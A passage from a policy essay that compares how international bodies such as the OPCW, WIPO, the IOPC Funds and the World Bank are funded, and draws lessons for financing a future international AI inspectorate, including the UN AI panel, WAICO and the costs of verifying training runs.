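The spending limit mainly affected the cases already under way. The court's rules allowed judges whose terms had ended to finish appeals they had started, and more than ten were pending. They completed only a few, the last in June 2020. One of the departing judges had reportedly refused to stay on for most of the pending appeals, so money was not the only obstacle.

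Control of the budget also gave Washington a way to object to a replacement for the court. In April 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a temporary system in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that agree to use it. That June the American ambassador argued that the WTO should not pay for the system's staff or arbitrators out of the common budget. The system has survived and gained members, but a government outside it can still appeal a ruling to the empty court, leaving the dispute unresolved.

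### Inspectors that large payers find useful

At first the main inspectorates seemed fairly safe from the American cuts that began in January 2025. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request contained nothing for UN peacekeeping, but Schaefer points out that it included money for the IAEA and the OPCW, along with NATO and the agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. The administration was sceptical of international organisations but had apparently decided that these were worth paying for.

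The money did not arrive as the request suggested. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, reported in October that two agencies faced limits on American funding, although the State Department credited them with advancing American security. One was evidently the OPCW and the other most likely the IAEA. The IAEA has little protection against a long delay in payment. American dues come to more than €100 million a year, and its fund for cash shortages holds about €15 million, which would cover less than two weeks of its regular budget.

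By mid-October the United States had paid only about 20% of its 2026 dues to the OPCW, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by the Russian news agency Prime in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. If the United States had paid nothing more since October, it accounted for roughly 70% of the gap. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The United States had earlier paid it extra to investigate that country's chemical weapons.

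The 2026 case probably resulted from the administration's long review of international organisations, during which it held back most payments, and does not look like an attempt to control the OPCW. American money also tends to reach the OPCW late in any year, because the American fiscal year starts in October. In 2002, by contrast, the United States wanted one official to leave and told members what would happen if he stayed.

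A large payer that values an inspectorate would hurt its own interests by withholding money, so its threats to do so are less believable. But the inspectorate can still lose the money through neglect. A finance official who holds back all foreign payments until a review ends may have no opinion about chemical weapons, yet the inspectors run out of cash just as they would if the delay were aimed at them.

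The OPCW had little spare money when the American funds failed to arrive. Members had kept its budget flat for most of the 2010s without allowing for inflation. In 2021 Fernando Arias, then its director-general, told them that it could not sustain its programmes on a flat budget, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. They relaxed the rule slightly for 2022 and 2023, then returned to it for the 2026–27 budget. India (2025) objected that this budget provided for only 210 industry inspections in 2026, down from 241 a year until a few years earlier. As in 2001, inspections of commercial plants were cut first.

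The shortfall of about €20 million is small compared with national defence budgets. Several of the OPCW's members could have covered it alone, but by late November they had not. A government that fills the gap saves the inspections, but it also shows Washington that someone else will pay. That may be why the WHO chose to shrink its budget rather than divide the American contribution among its other members.

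## International bodies that raise their own income

The chemical weapons inspectorate ran short of cash in 2026 mainly because one government had not paid most of its dues. A few international bodies have avoided this risk by collecting most of their income themselves. The European Coal and Steel Community taxed producers. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) charges for handling patent and trademark applications. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) bill companies that receive oil by sea. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) earn interest on loans.

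| Body | Who pays | Who sets the amount | What happens to a payer who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | Coal and steel producers | Its executive, up to a limit | Surcharge, enforceable in national courts |
| WIPO | Patent and trademark applicants | Member states, in a list of fees | The application lapses |
| IOPC Funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Member states, every year | Interest, then legal action |
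| World Bank and IMF | Governments that borrow | Boards that represent member states | No new loans |

### A European tax on coal and steel

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed in 1951 to form the European Coal and Steel Community, which put their coal and steel industries under common rules. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who were independent of governments. Articles 49 and 50 of the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* let the High Authority collect levies directly from producers. It could set the rate itself up to 1% of the average value of their output, but a higher rate needed the approval of two thirds of the Council, where each government had a seat.

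According to De Feo's *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU* (2015), the High Authority listed 574 mining firms and 434 iron and steel firms and appointed 20 banks to collect their payments. Maufort's *The resources of the ECSC* explains that firms paid the Community directly and attached a statement justifying the amount. The High Authority could check these statements and fine a firm that knowingly gave false information.

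The High Authority could charge a firm that paid late a surcharge of up to 5% for every quarter of delay. At a rate of 0.9%, a steelworks with output valued at 10 million owed 90,000, and paying a year late could add up to 18,000. The UN has never charged its members interest on late dues.

The ECSC levy started at 0.3% in January 1953 and reached its peak of 0.9% that July, according to CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)*. The High Authority set the rate high at first to build up a reserve, which helped it borrow. In 1954 it borrowed $100 million from the American government and lent the money on for industrial investment and workers' housing. It then lowered the levy, which stayed between 0.2% and 0.35% from 1957 until the early 1990s. From 1998 the rate was zero, because the Community had enough money to last until its treaty expired in 2002.

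The levy paid for the High Authority's staff and research, so no member government could cause a cash crisis by refusing to pay. But the High Authority still needed governments' consent to use some of its most important powers. Under Article 58, it could limit production in a slump only if the Council agreed. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for that agreement and the Council refused.

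De Feo finds that the High Authority also always consulted the Council before setting the levy, although the treaty required this only for rates above 1%. It became even more cautious after 1954, when the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army and the High Authority saw how reluctant states were to give up sovereignty.

The limits of the levy became clearest in the steel crisis of the 1970s. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's work. The Community's 1978 budget was short by about 32 million units of account, the European accounting currency. The Commission could have covered this by raising the levy from 0.29% to 0.38% without anyone's approval. But steel firms were already in trouble and nobody wanted to tax them more, so the Commission asked member governments for a special contribution. The governments paid, but the European Parliament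 complained repeatedly that the arrangement endangered the Community's financial autonomy.

### Fees for patents and trademarks

WIPO is a UN agency that runs international filing systems for patents, trademarks and designs. An inventor who wants patents in many countries can file one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, usually at a national patent office, which collects WIPO's filing fee and passes it on. WIPO publishes the application and sends it to other countries' offices, which each decide whether to grant a patent.

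Fees bring in about 96% of WIPO's income, according to its *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. In July 2025, members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that expects income of 945 million Swiss francs and spending of about 885 million, with a planned surplus of 60 million. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting more than 2,600 jobs at the UN.

A government could order its patent office to stop passing on the fees, or it could leave the treaty. Either step would hurt its own inventors, who would have to file separately in every country. Withholding UN dues, by contrast, often harms people elsewhere.

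WIPO's main financial worry is a fall in patent applications. *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported that WIPO's director-general, Francis Gurry, had warned members that year about outside risks to its finances. The patent system supplied about 75% of the budget at the time. Applicants from China, the United States and Japan filed more than 60% of applications under it in 2024, so a recession or a change in patent strategy in those countries could cost WIPO more than losing all its members' dues.

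Governments whose companies pay most of the fees sometimes treat the money as partly theirs. WIPO also runs the Lisbon system, which protects product names tied to a place, such as Roquefort. The United States objected when some of Lisbon's members extended it in 2015. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that American delegates did not want income from the patent and trademark systems to cover Lisbon's deficit. Although American dues were tiny, the delegates could press the point in budget talks, where members usually decide by consensus.

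### Does WIPO favour the companies that file?

Critics have long accused WIPO of serving patent owners. The law professor James Boyle argued in 2004 that it treated stronger intellectual property rights as good in themselves and neglected the benefits of free access to knowledge. WIPO has a financial reason to do so, since its income grows with the number of applications.

But WIPO's founding convention of 1967 made promoting the protection of intellectual property part of its job, eleven years before the patent system received its first application. WIPO would probably have favoured strong protection even if it had been funded by dues. It also does not decide which patents to grant, so any bias is more likely to appear in its advice to poorer countries and the treaties it prepares than in its handling of applications.

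WIPO's members have sometimes acted against the wishes of large patent filers. In 2007 they adopted 45 recommendations to make its work more useful to developing countries, after a campaign led by Argentina and Brazil. In May 2024 they agreed on a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose where they got any genetic material their invention depends on. Parts of the drug and biotechnology industries had resisted such a rule for more than twenty years. The treaty does, however, limit the penalties for breaking it.

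In the talks on the 2026–27 budget, the United States wanted WIPO to drop all references to the UN's development goals and keep to intellectual property. Izquierdo, a lawyer who followed the talks, reports that most countries disagreed and the references stayed. These decisions show that fee payers do not control WIPO's members. They are weaker evidence about its staff, whose everyday advice to governments is harder to observe.

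### Bills for oil spills

When a tanker spills oil, its owner's insurance pays for the first part of the damage. If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund, the main IOPC fund, pays fishermen, hotels, governments and others who have lost money, up to a limit. The fund has 122 member states but charges companies rather than governments.

Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. It makes no difference whether the oil came from abroad or from another port in the same country. The IOPC Funds (2025) describe the process:

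1. Each member state reports the name of every such receiver and how much oil it took in.
2. The Assembly, where all member states sit, decides how much money the fund needs.
3. The fund's director divides that sum by the total tonnage and sends each receiver a bill.
4. The receiver pays the fund directly, normally by 1 March.

For 2025 the Assembly set a general levy of £8 million to cover administration and smaller claims. Receivers took in about 1.445 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, so each paid roughly half a penny per tonne. The Assembly added separate levies for three large spills, including £15 million for the *Marine Honour* spill in Singapore in June 2024. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years owed about £236,000 for all the levies together.

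A company's charge for a large spill depends on how much oil it received in the year before the spill, so it cannot reduce its bill by importing less afterwards. When the fund has settled all claims from a spill, it returns what is left to the contributors. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the fund collected £118 million and later gave back £51.2 million. The fund's officials therefore have little chance to build up money of their own.

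Members can also shift the cost between countries. A supplementary fund for very large oil spills initially limited what oil receivers in any one country paid to 20% of total contributions. Companies in Japan had received almost 32% of the oil used to calculate the first levy, so companies elsewhere paid more to make up the difference. The limit lapsed in 2010.

### When a state does not report its receivers

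The fund cannot bill a company it does not know about, so if a government sends no report, the charge per tonne goes up for everyone else. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports missing. The Dominican Republic had sent none for 26 years and Syria none for 16, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026).

The convention makes a state liable for losses caused by its failure to report (IOPC Funds, *Text of Conventions*, 2025), but the Assembly decides whether to demand the money. It has mostly used other penalties. If a state is two or more reports behind, the fund assesses that government's own claims after a spill but withholds payment until the reports arrive. The same penalty applies when a company in the country has owed money for two years. Private victims keep their right to compensation.

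By the end of February 2026 this penalty applied to 15 states, including Russia, where contributions were overdue. A milder one, which bars states from the fund's executive committee and from nominating its auditors, applied to 36 (IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026)). These penalties have little effect on a government that does not expect a spill or want a committee seat.

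In 2023 the Assembly allowed the director to issue bills based on estimates. The staff estimated oil receipts in six states, including the Dominican Republic and Syria, invited the governments to correct the figures, and sent the first such invoices in March 2025. A state can no longer shield its companies from a bill just by not reporting their receipts, though collecting the money may still require help from its courts.

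Companies that receive a bill nearly always pay. In September 2023 only 0.25% of all the contributions the fund had ever levied were outstanding, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*, whereas the UN had not collected 23% of its regular dues for 2025 by the end of that year. The 0.25% understates the fund's shortfall, because it excludes oil that no government reported. The fund's bills are also small compared with the price of oil, and the companies that pay them do not object to its mission. The fund judges claims for damage and does not inspect its contributors or order them to stop anything.

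Outsiders can still interrupt payments. Sanctions have prevented Iranian contributors from paying into the oil spill fund, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*. A state that can influence the world's banks may therefore be able to cut off part of a body's own income, even if it owes that body nothing.

### Lending income and votes at the World Bank and IMF

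The World Bank's main lending arm borrows cheaply on bond markets because its member governments promise to supply more capital if it gets into trouble. It lends the money to middle-income countries at a slightly higher rate. It also earns income by investing the capital that governments have already paid in. The IMF lends its members' currencies to countries in financial difficulty and charges borrowers more than it pays the members who supply the money.

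Neither the IMF nor the World Bank needs yearly dues to pay its staff, so the halts in American payments in 2025 did not threaten their payrolls as they did the UN's. But votes at both depend largely on the capital each member has supplied. The United States has about 16% of the votes at each, enough to block the most important decisions alone, because those need 85%. By custom, the World Bank's president has always been an American.

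The IMF's finances show that this veto can matter even to a body with its own income. By 2007 large borrowers such as Brazil and Argentina had repaid their loans early, and the IMF's earnings no longer covered its costs. It cut about 380 jobs and planned to sell 403 tonnes of gold and invest the profits to depend less on lending. The sale needed 85% of the votes, so it required the consent of the United States, the IMF's largest member. American law required Congress to approve the sale first, which it did in June 2009.

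Large members also have influence when one of these bodies wants to grow. In 2018 governments agreed to give the World Bank's main lending arm $7.5 billion in new capital. The American government, which had been reluctant, won higher charges for richer borrowers such as China and limits on the growth of staff pay. The Bank could have kept lending without the money, but on a smaller scale.

The economists Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that countries receive more World Bank projects, but not larger loans, while they hold a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A likely reason is that the Bank's large shareholders want those countries' votes.

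In June 2025 the Bank's board ended a long-standing ban on financing nuclear power, as the Trump administration had wanted. American pressure was only one cause, since the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, also wanted the change and a new German government had dropped its country's opposition. But the United States still helped to change the Bank's policy without withholding any dues, in the same year that it paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget.

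### Dependence on the paying industry

A body funded by an industry depends on how well that industry does, even if no company ever makes a demand of it. The Coal and Steel Community needed the most money during slumps, when it helped retrain workers who had lost their jobs and steel firms could least afford to pay. The IMF has the opposite problem, since it earns the most when many countries are in crisis and its income falls when it is succeeding.

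Officials may also avoid decisions that would shrink the activity that funds them. WIPO, for example, would lose income if countries made patents much harder to get. There is little direct evidence that this incentive has changed WIPO's conduct, but it would be stronger for a body that had to order its payers to stop doing something profitable.

The oil spill system reduces this risk by drawing money from two industries with opposed interests. Shipowners and their insurers pay the first part of a claim, and oil receivers pay the rest. If either group bears more than 60% of total costs over time, an agreement between the 1992 Fund and the insurers requires corrective measures (Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*). Each side has a reason to notice if the rules start to favour the other. This helps to share costs fairly, but both industries could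 still want smaller payments to victims.

### Less control over the budget

Having its own income can also make an international body's officials less accountable to governments, no matter who supplies it. In 2012 it became public that WIPO had sent computers to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran, both under UN sanctions. An outside review sharply criticised the decision, although the Security Council's sanctions committees did not find that WIPO had broken the rules. Members of Congress were angry but had little money to withhold, since American dues to WIPO were about $1.2 million a year. In 2014 Congress required a 15% cut in dues to UN agencies that failed to protect whistleblowers. For WIPO, that would have been about $180,000, or 0.05% of its yearly income.

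WIPO's members still have other ways to control it, because they approve its budget and choose its head. In 2020 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate for director-general, Wang Binying, and a committee of member states chose Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28. Washington could win without financial leverage as long as enough other governments voted with it.

The Coal and Steel Community began with weaker checks on its spending. Its parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote but had no power over the levy. In 1955 the High Authority lowered the rate without telling the assembly. After members protested, it began to inform them in advance and justify its decisions. The assembly gained influence through public argument, without any control of the money, and in 1961 the High Authority accepted the 0.30% rate that a parliamentary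 committee had asked for.

Officials at the IOPC Funds have the least freedom. Governments set the levy every year, approve the administrative budget (£5.9 million for 2026) and require the Funds to return surpluses. A majority of members could therefore cut off their money, but a single government could not. This arrangement keeps governments in charge of a body's total spending and protects it from a single payer, but not from most governments losing interest in its work.

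### Congress and the idea of a UN tax

In January 1996, as the UN struggled with unpaid American dues, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested in a lecture at Oxford that the UN might one day raise money from a small charge on international transactions, such as air travel or currency trades. This would have made the UN less dependent on governments that did not pay. He did not plan to impose the charge and had no power to do so.

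Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and a presidential candidate, responded that month with a bill to stop American payments to UN bodies that tried to tax Americans. The bill did not pass, but Congress put similar restrictions into other laws. Spending acts barred voluntary American contributions to the UN if it taxed any American. Under the Helms-Biden law of 1999, the United States could pay its arrears to the UN only if the government certified that UN bodies had neither taxed Americans nor formally promoted such a tax.

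That law made an exception for WIPO. Congress could accept an international body that charged American companies for a service they had chosen to buy. It objected to a compulsory charge for purposes that other governments might decide, and to losing its power over the UN's budget. Congress was using American arrears as leverage at the time, and a tax that replaced the missing money would have ended that leverage.

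In 2006 France began charging air passengers a small tax and gave much of the proceeds to Unitaid, an international fund that buys medicines for poorer countries. A few other countries did the same. But national governments collect the tax and can spend it on something else, so Unitaid depends on their decisions much as it would if they made ordinary donations.

### The fight over a shipping charge

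Governments have come closest to a worldwide levy with a plan at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework set limits on the greenhouse gases that ships could emit per unit of energy they used. Ships that exceeded these limits would have to buy "remedial units", at $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions.

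Forecasts put the income at more than $10 billion a year, compared with an IMO budget of roughly £40 million. The money would have gone into a separate fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries, so it would not have paid the agency's ordinary costs. But it would have given an international body far more compulsory income from companies than WIPO or the oil spill funds have ever had.

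Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), four members of Trump's cabinet, called the plan "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans". The United States had little leverage through its dues, because the IMO charges members mainly by the size of their merchant fleets and the American fleet is small. Instead, a week before the vote to adopt the framework, it threatened the framework's supporters with penalties including sanctions and visa restrictions, as AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reported.

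On 17 October 2025 members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia had proposed the delay, and oil exporters had opposed the charge long before the American threats. Some other governments worried about higher freight costs. But the draft had passed easily six months earlier, so the threats probably changed enough votes to affect the result. The opponents also had an easier task, since a delay needed only a simple majority and adoption would have needed two thirds.

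The postponed vote did not take place in December 2026 either. Members instead approved the outline of a weaker text, which they will discuss in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on the rules harder. Several delegations have also argued that the treaty that members are trying to amend does not allow compulsory contributions (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*).

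Most members still support the original framework, including China, Brazil and the European Union. A majority has not been enough, partly because opponents of a global charge cannot easily escape it by staying out. British firms paid no levy to the Coal and Steel Community until Britain joined in 1973, and the United States has its own system instead of belonging to the oil spill funds. A shipping charge, however, would apply to any large ship trading with countries that enforced it, whatever its flag, so a hostile government had good reason to stop everyone from adopting it. A world AI enforcer that charged AI companies everywhere would give hostile governments the same reason to block it.

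The new shipping text would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut emissions, an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who said nobody really knew how this would work. The delegate warned that small island states will be the last to benefit if the shipowners choose the projects and expect a return. Companies would still have to spend money, but they could choose what it funds, as governments do when they earmark gifts to the UN.

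## Who pays for international AI bodies, existing and proposed

No international body can yet inspect AI companies or charge them a levy. As of late 2026, international AI bodies summarise research, spread the use of AI or test models for national governments. Governments pay for most of this work through dues, gifts and national budgets, and private donors pay for some of it.

### A UN panel with no budget of its own

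The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Its 40 experts publish a yearly report summarizing research on AI, but they cannot set or enforce rules.

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly gave the Panel no new money and told the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources and mandates". Those resources were about to shrink in the UN's budget crisis. The Assembly also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, on condition that the donations are made public.

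In February 2026 a journalist asked Guterres how the UN could support the Panel when it expected to run out of money in July, the month the Panel's first report was due. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

The July report named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund set up by eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel did not publish the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind support. Some of the support may have been in kind, since Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Spain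 offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

Neither the United States nor China is among the four, though both contribute indirectly to the extent that their UN dues pay for the staff who help the Panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the experts' appointment, and its delegate said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported.

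A donor has no formal way to change the Panel's findings. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the results. But the secretariat works in a system that competes for donations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes UN bodies fighting over AI mandates as donor money shrinks. Governments therefore did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates it, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

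Tucker and colleagues say they found no evidence that donors control the Panel. They want it to use pooled money instead of earmarked national gifts, so that nobody can connect one government's support to a particular piece of work. Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (September 2026) that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses.

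An investor in those companies might want a reassuring report, but the Panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This is some evidence against the suspicion, though it is inconclusive because several early funders of AI companies have long worried about catastrophic risks themselves. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gave those risks too much space compared with the harm that existing systems do. They suggest that this emphasis reflects the research interests of the Panel's prominent members, which could happen without any pressure from donors.

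The Panel also receives support from its experts' employers that does not appear in any list of gifts. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official said the experts would not be paid, so they rely on their regular jobs for income. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. The Panel depends on the industry for evidence too. Its report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues note that much of the report's own evidence about AI's abilities comes from those developers or people close to them. A better-funded panel could commission its own tests, though the Panel's mandate is only to review existing research.

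The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel during its session that opens in September 2027.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, but not the United States or any member of the European Union.

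WAICO's stated tasks are to help members obtain and use AI, match suppliers with buyers, and coordinate rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. According to an analysis of the agreement by the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), WAICO can receive annual dues, outside gifts and revenue from projects. Governments, companies, other international bodies and individuals may give money if WAICO's Council, where every member has a seat, approves. Gifts must not distort or restrict the organisation's purposes.

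The Council will base dues on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses to charge its members, where a country in the top class pays 100 times as much as one in the class for the least developed countries. The gap is far wider on the UN scale, where China pays about 20,000 times the minimum. If China were in the top postal class and owed WAICO $10 million, one of the poorest members would owe $100,000. On the UN scale, that member could owe as little as $500.

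The Council may also take members' wealth into account, so poor countries' bills could be lower. But if the Council stays close to the postal classes, it cannot raise a large budget from dues without charging those countries more than they are used to paying. Most of the money would then have to come from gifts, and China is the member with the strongest reason to give.

China has already promised help in kind, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries that it announced alongside the launch, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová also lists regional cooperation centres and a weather warning system that uses AI. She says that little is known about WAICO's funding, and that WAICO seems mostly to group together things China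 was already doing with individual countries. If so, China can keep choosing what it pays for, whatever the Council decides about the shared budget.

China has no veto in the Council. Members decide by consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided two thirds of the members are present. With 38 members, as few as 18 votes could reject a Chinese gift or accept one from an American company. But members that joined to get Chinese training and technology have little reason to use this power against China.

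The balance could be very different at the start, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Mchunu (2026) reported in November, in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, that China's legislature had ratified it. If only two small countries followed, China would pay nearly all the dues, and the three could write the financial rules before other members joined.

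### National institutes that work together

A third arrangement leaves both money and staff with national governments. In November 2024, nine governments and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models. Each government pays for its own institute, so the sums differ widely. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million from the government in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

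No member can stop another's institute from working by withholding money, but a government that loses interest can shrink its own institute without breaking any promise to the other members. A national institute also answers to ministers who may want their country's AI companies to succeed, so other governments have reason to doubt its findings about those companies.

| Body | Who pays | Where it is based | Can it inspect AI developers? |
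|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The UN, three governments and a private fund | The UN | No |
| WAICO | Members, through dues, and donors the Council approves | Shanghai | No |
| Network of national institutes | Each government, for its own institute | Members' own countries | Mostly only if developers agree |

Some of the largest sums under discussion would go toward spreading AI rather than checking it. Guterres has promoted a Global Fund on AI that aims to raise $3 billion for basic capacity in developing countries, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). Governments that would oppose inspections could still support such a fund, because it would benefit them without restricting anyone.

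### When the main payers are the ones inspected

An enforcer would do most of its work in the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

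If an enforcer cost $500 million a year and used the UN scale, the United States would owe $110 million and China about $100 million. If it charged members by their share of computing power instead, the United States would owe $375 million and China $75 million. That would seem fair, since each member's charge would follow the amount of inspection it needed, but an American default would leave the enforcer with a quarter of its budget.

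The nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, has less of this problem. The United States is its largest payer, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states, including the United States and China, to have nuclear weapons, and these two choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Most IAEA inspections therefore take place in countries that pay much less. The chemical weapons inspectorate is a closer comparison for a world AI enforcer, since the United States and Russia were paying for the inspection of their own stockpiles, often late.

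Rivalry between the United States and China could make funding more reliable. Each government would want inspectors in the other's data centres, and would risk losing those inspections if it stopped paying. Governments paid for the extra monitoring in Iran for a similar reason.

This protection is weakest when it is most needed, which is when a government has decided to break the limits. Such a government would gain from closing the whole inspectorate, even though it would then know less about its rival. It might also have good intelligence of its own and think it could manage without inspectors. Withholding money would be a convenient way to weaken inspections, because the government could blame its legislature or a slow budget and would not have to refuse entry to inspectors.

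Other countries could replace the missing money more easily than the missing knowledge. Japan and Germany could cover an American debt of $110 million. But according to the Panel's report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and the computing power and evaluation skills are concentrated where companies build AI.

### What proposed authorities would have to pay for

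The main proposals for an international authority differ greatly in how much work they would give it. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether governments regulate their AI companies to an agreed standard. Members would restrict trade in AI chips and AI products with states that failed the check. National regulators would inspect the companies day to day, so the international staff could be small.

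The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering, already works somewhat like this. Its small secretariat organises the reviews, and member governments lend officials to carry them out. This keeps costs low, but an AI organisation run this way would have to rely on American and Chinese regulators to report honestly on companies their governments consider important to national security.

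A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, would give inspectors a much larger job. It would cap the computing power used to train models and require monitoring of clusters with more than about 16 leading chips. Such a cluster costs roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to track universities and small firms as well as giant data centres. Most of the money would probably go to staff, travel and monitoring equipment, and the total would grow with the number of sites.

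*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would add an international laboratory to an authority that supervises AI. A frontier research laboratory needs far more computing power than an inspectorate does. Adding one would also make the authority's budget harder to protect, because a member could fund the research it hoped to benefit from and underfund the inspectors, much as the United States once did at the test-ban organisation.

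None of these authorities was close to existing in 2026. Magliveras wrote in August that the UN was not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The yearly UN meeting on AI governance, which began in Geneva in July, has no power to regulate. However, its next chairs are to seek agreement in 2027 on priorities for international cooperation.

### How much computing power inspectors need

An enforcer would need computers to test finished models and to check what developers say about training. In one proposed check, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors then pick a few short stretches and repeat them with the same data to see whether they get the same result. They could catch a developer that had lied about the training without repeating all of it.

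Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and inspectors repeat a thousandth of it, or 10²³. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 250 million seconds, or 69,000 hours. A thousand such chips could finish in three days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the check would cost about $140,000.

Even a modest inspectorate could afford this. Deciding whose chips to use is harder. A developer would not want to send a valuable model to a computer in another country, or to one owned by a competitor. Inspectors could use the developer's own machines, but they would have to make sure nobody had tampered with them. To avoid both problems, the enforcer would probably have to own secure equipment and install it near the data centres it inspects, which would cost much more than renting.

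### Chips and experts as gifts

Companies and governments could offer to supply this equipment for free. Britain's institute has already accepted similar help. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on controlling AI. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Neither company gained formal control over the institute's tests, and the research may be valuable. But a company that provides computing power to an inspectorate could see how much the inspectorate uses and when, and could decline to renew the offer after an unwelcome finding.

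A company's government, rather than the company itself, might decide whether an enforcer keeps access to the company's AI models or chips. Tucker and colleagues describe how an American export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. An enforcer that relied on American models or rented American chips could lose them in the same way, even if the company wanted to keep helping and the American government had paid its dues to the enforcer in full.

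Donated equipment also needs replacing. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a donor that equipped an enforcer once would soon have another chance to set terms. Relying on members for equipment can also cause delays. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, include the United States and China and contribute mostly parts made by their own industries. Late or faulty parts have added years to the project. Members like this arrangement because it creates work at home, but the project cannot easily buy a missing part elsewhere. An enforcer whose monitoring equipment came from the states it inspected would risk sabotage as well as delay.

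Skilled staff would be even harder to replace. Leading AI companies pay their best researchers far more than any international body pays its officials, so an enforcer might have to borrow people. The IAEA does this with experts whose governments pay their salaries. An AI researcher on loan from a company would know how developers might hide a training run, but would also expect to return to that company. The enforcer could bar borrowed researchers from inspecting their own employer, but with so few leading developers, they would spend their time inspecting its competitors.

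## Funding designs for a world AI enforcer compared

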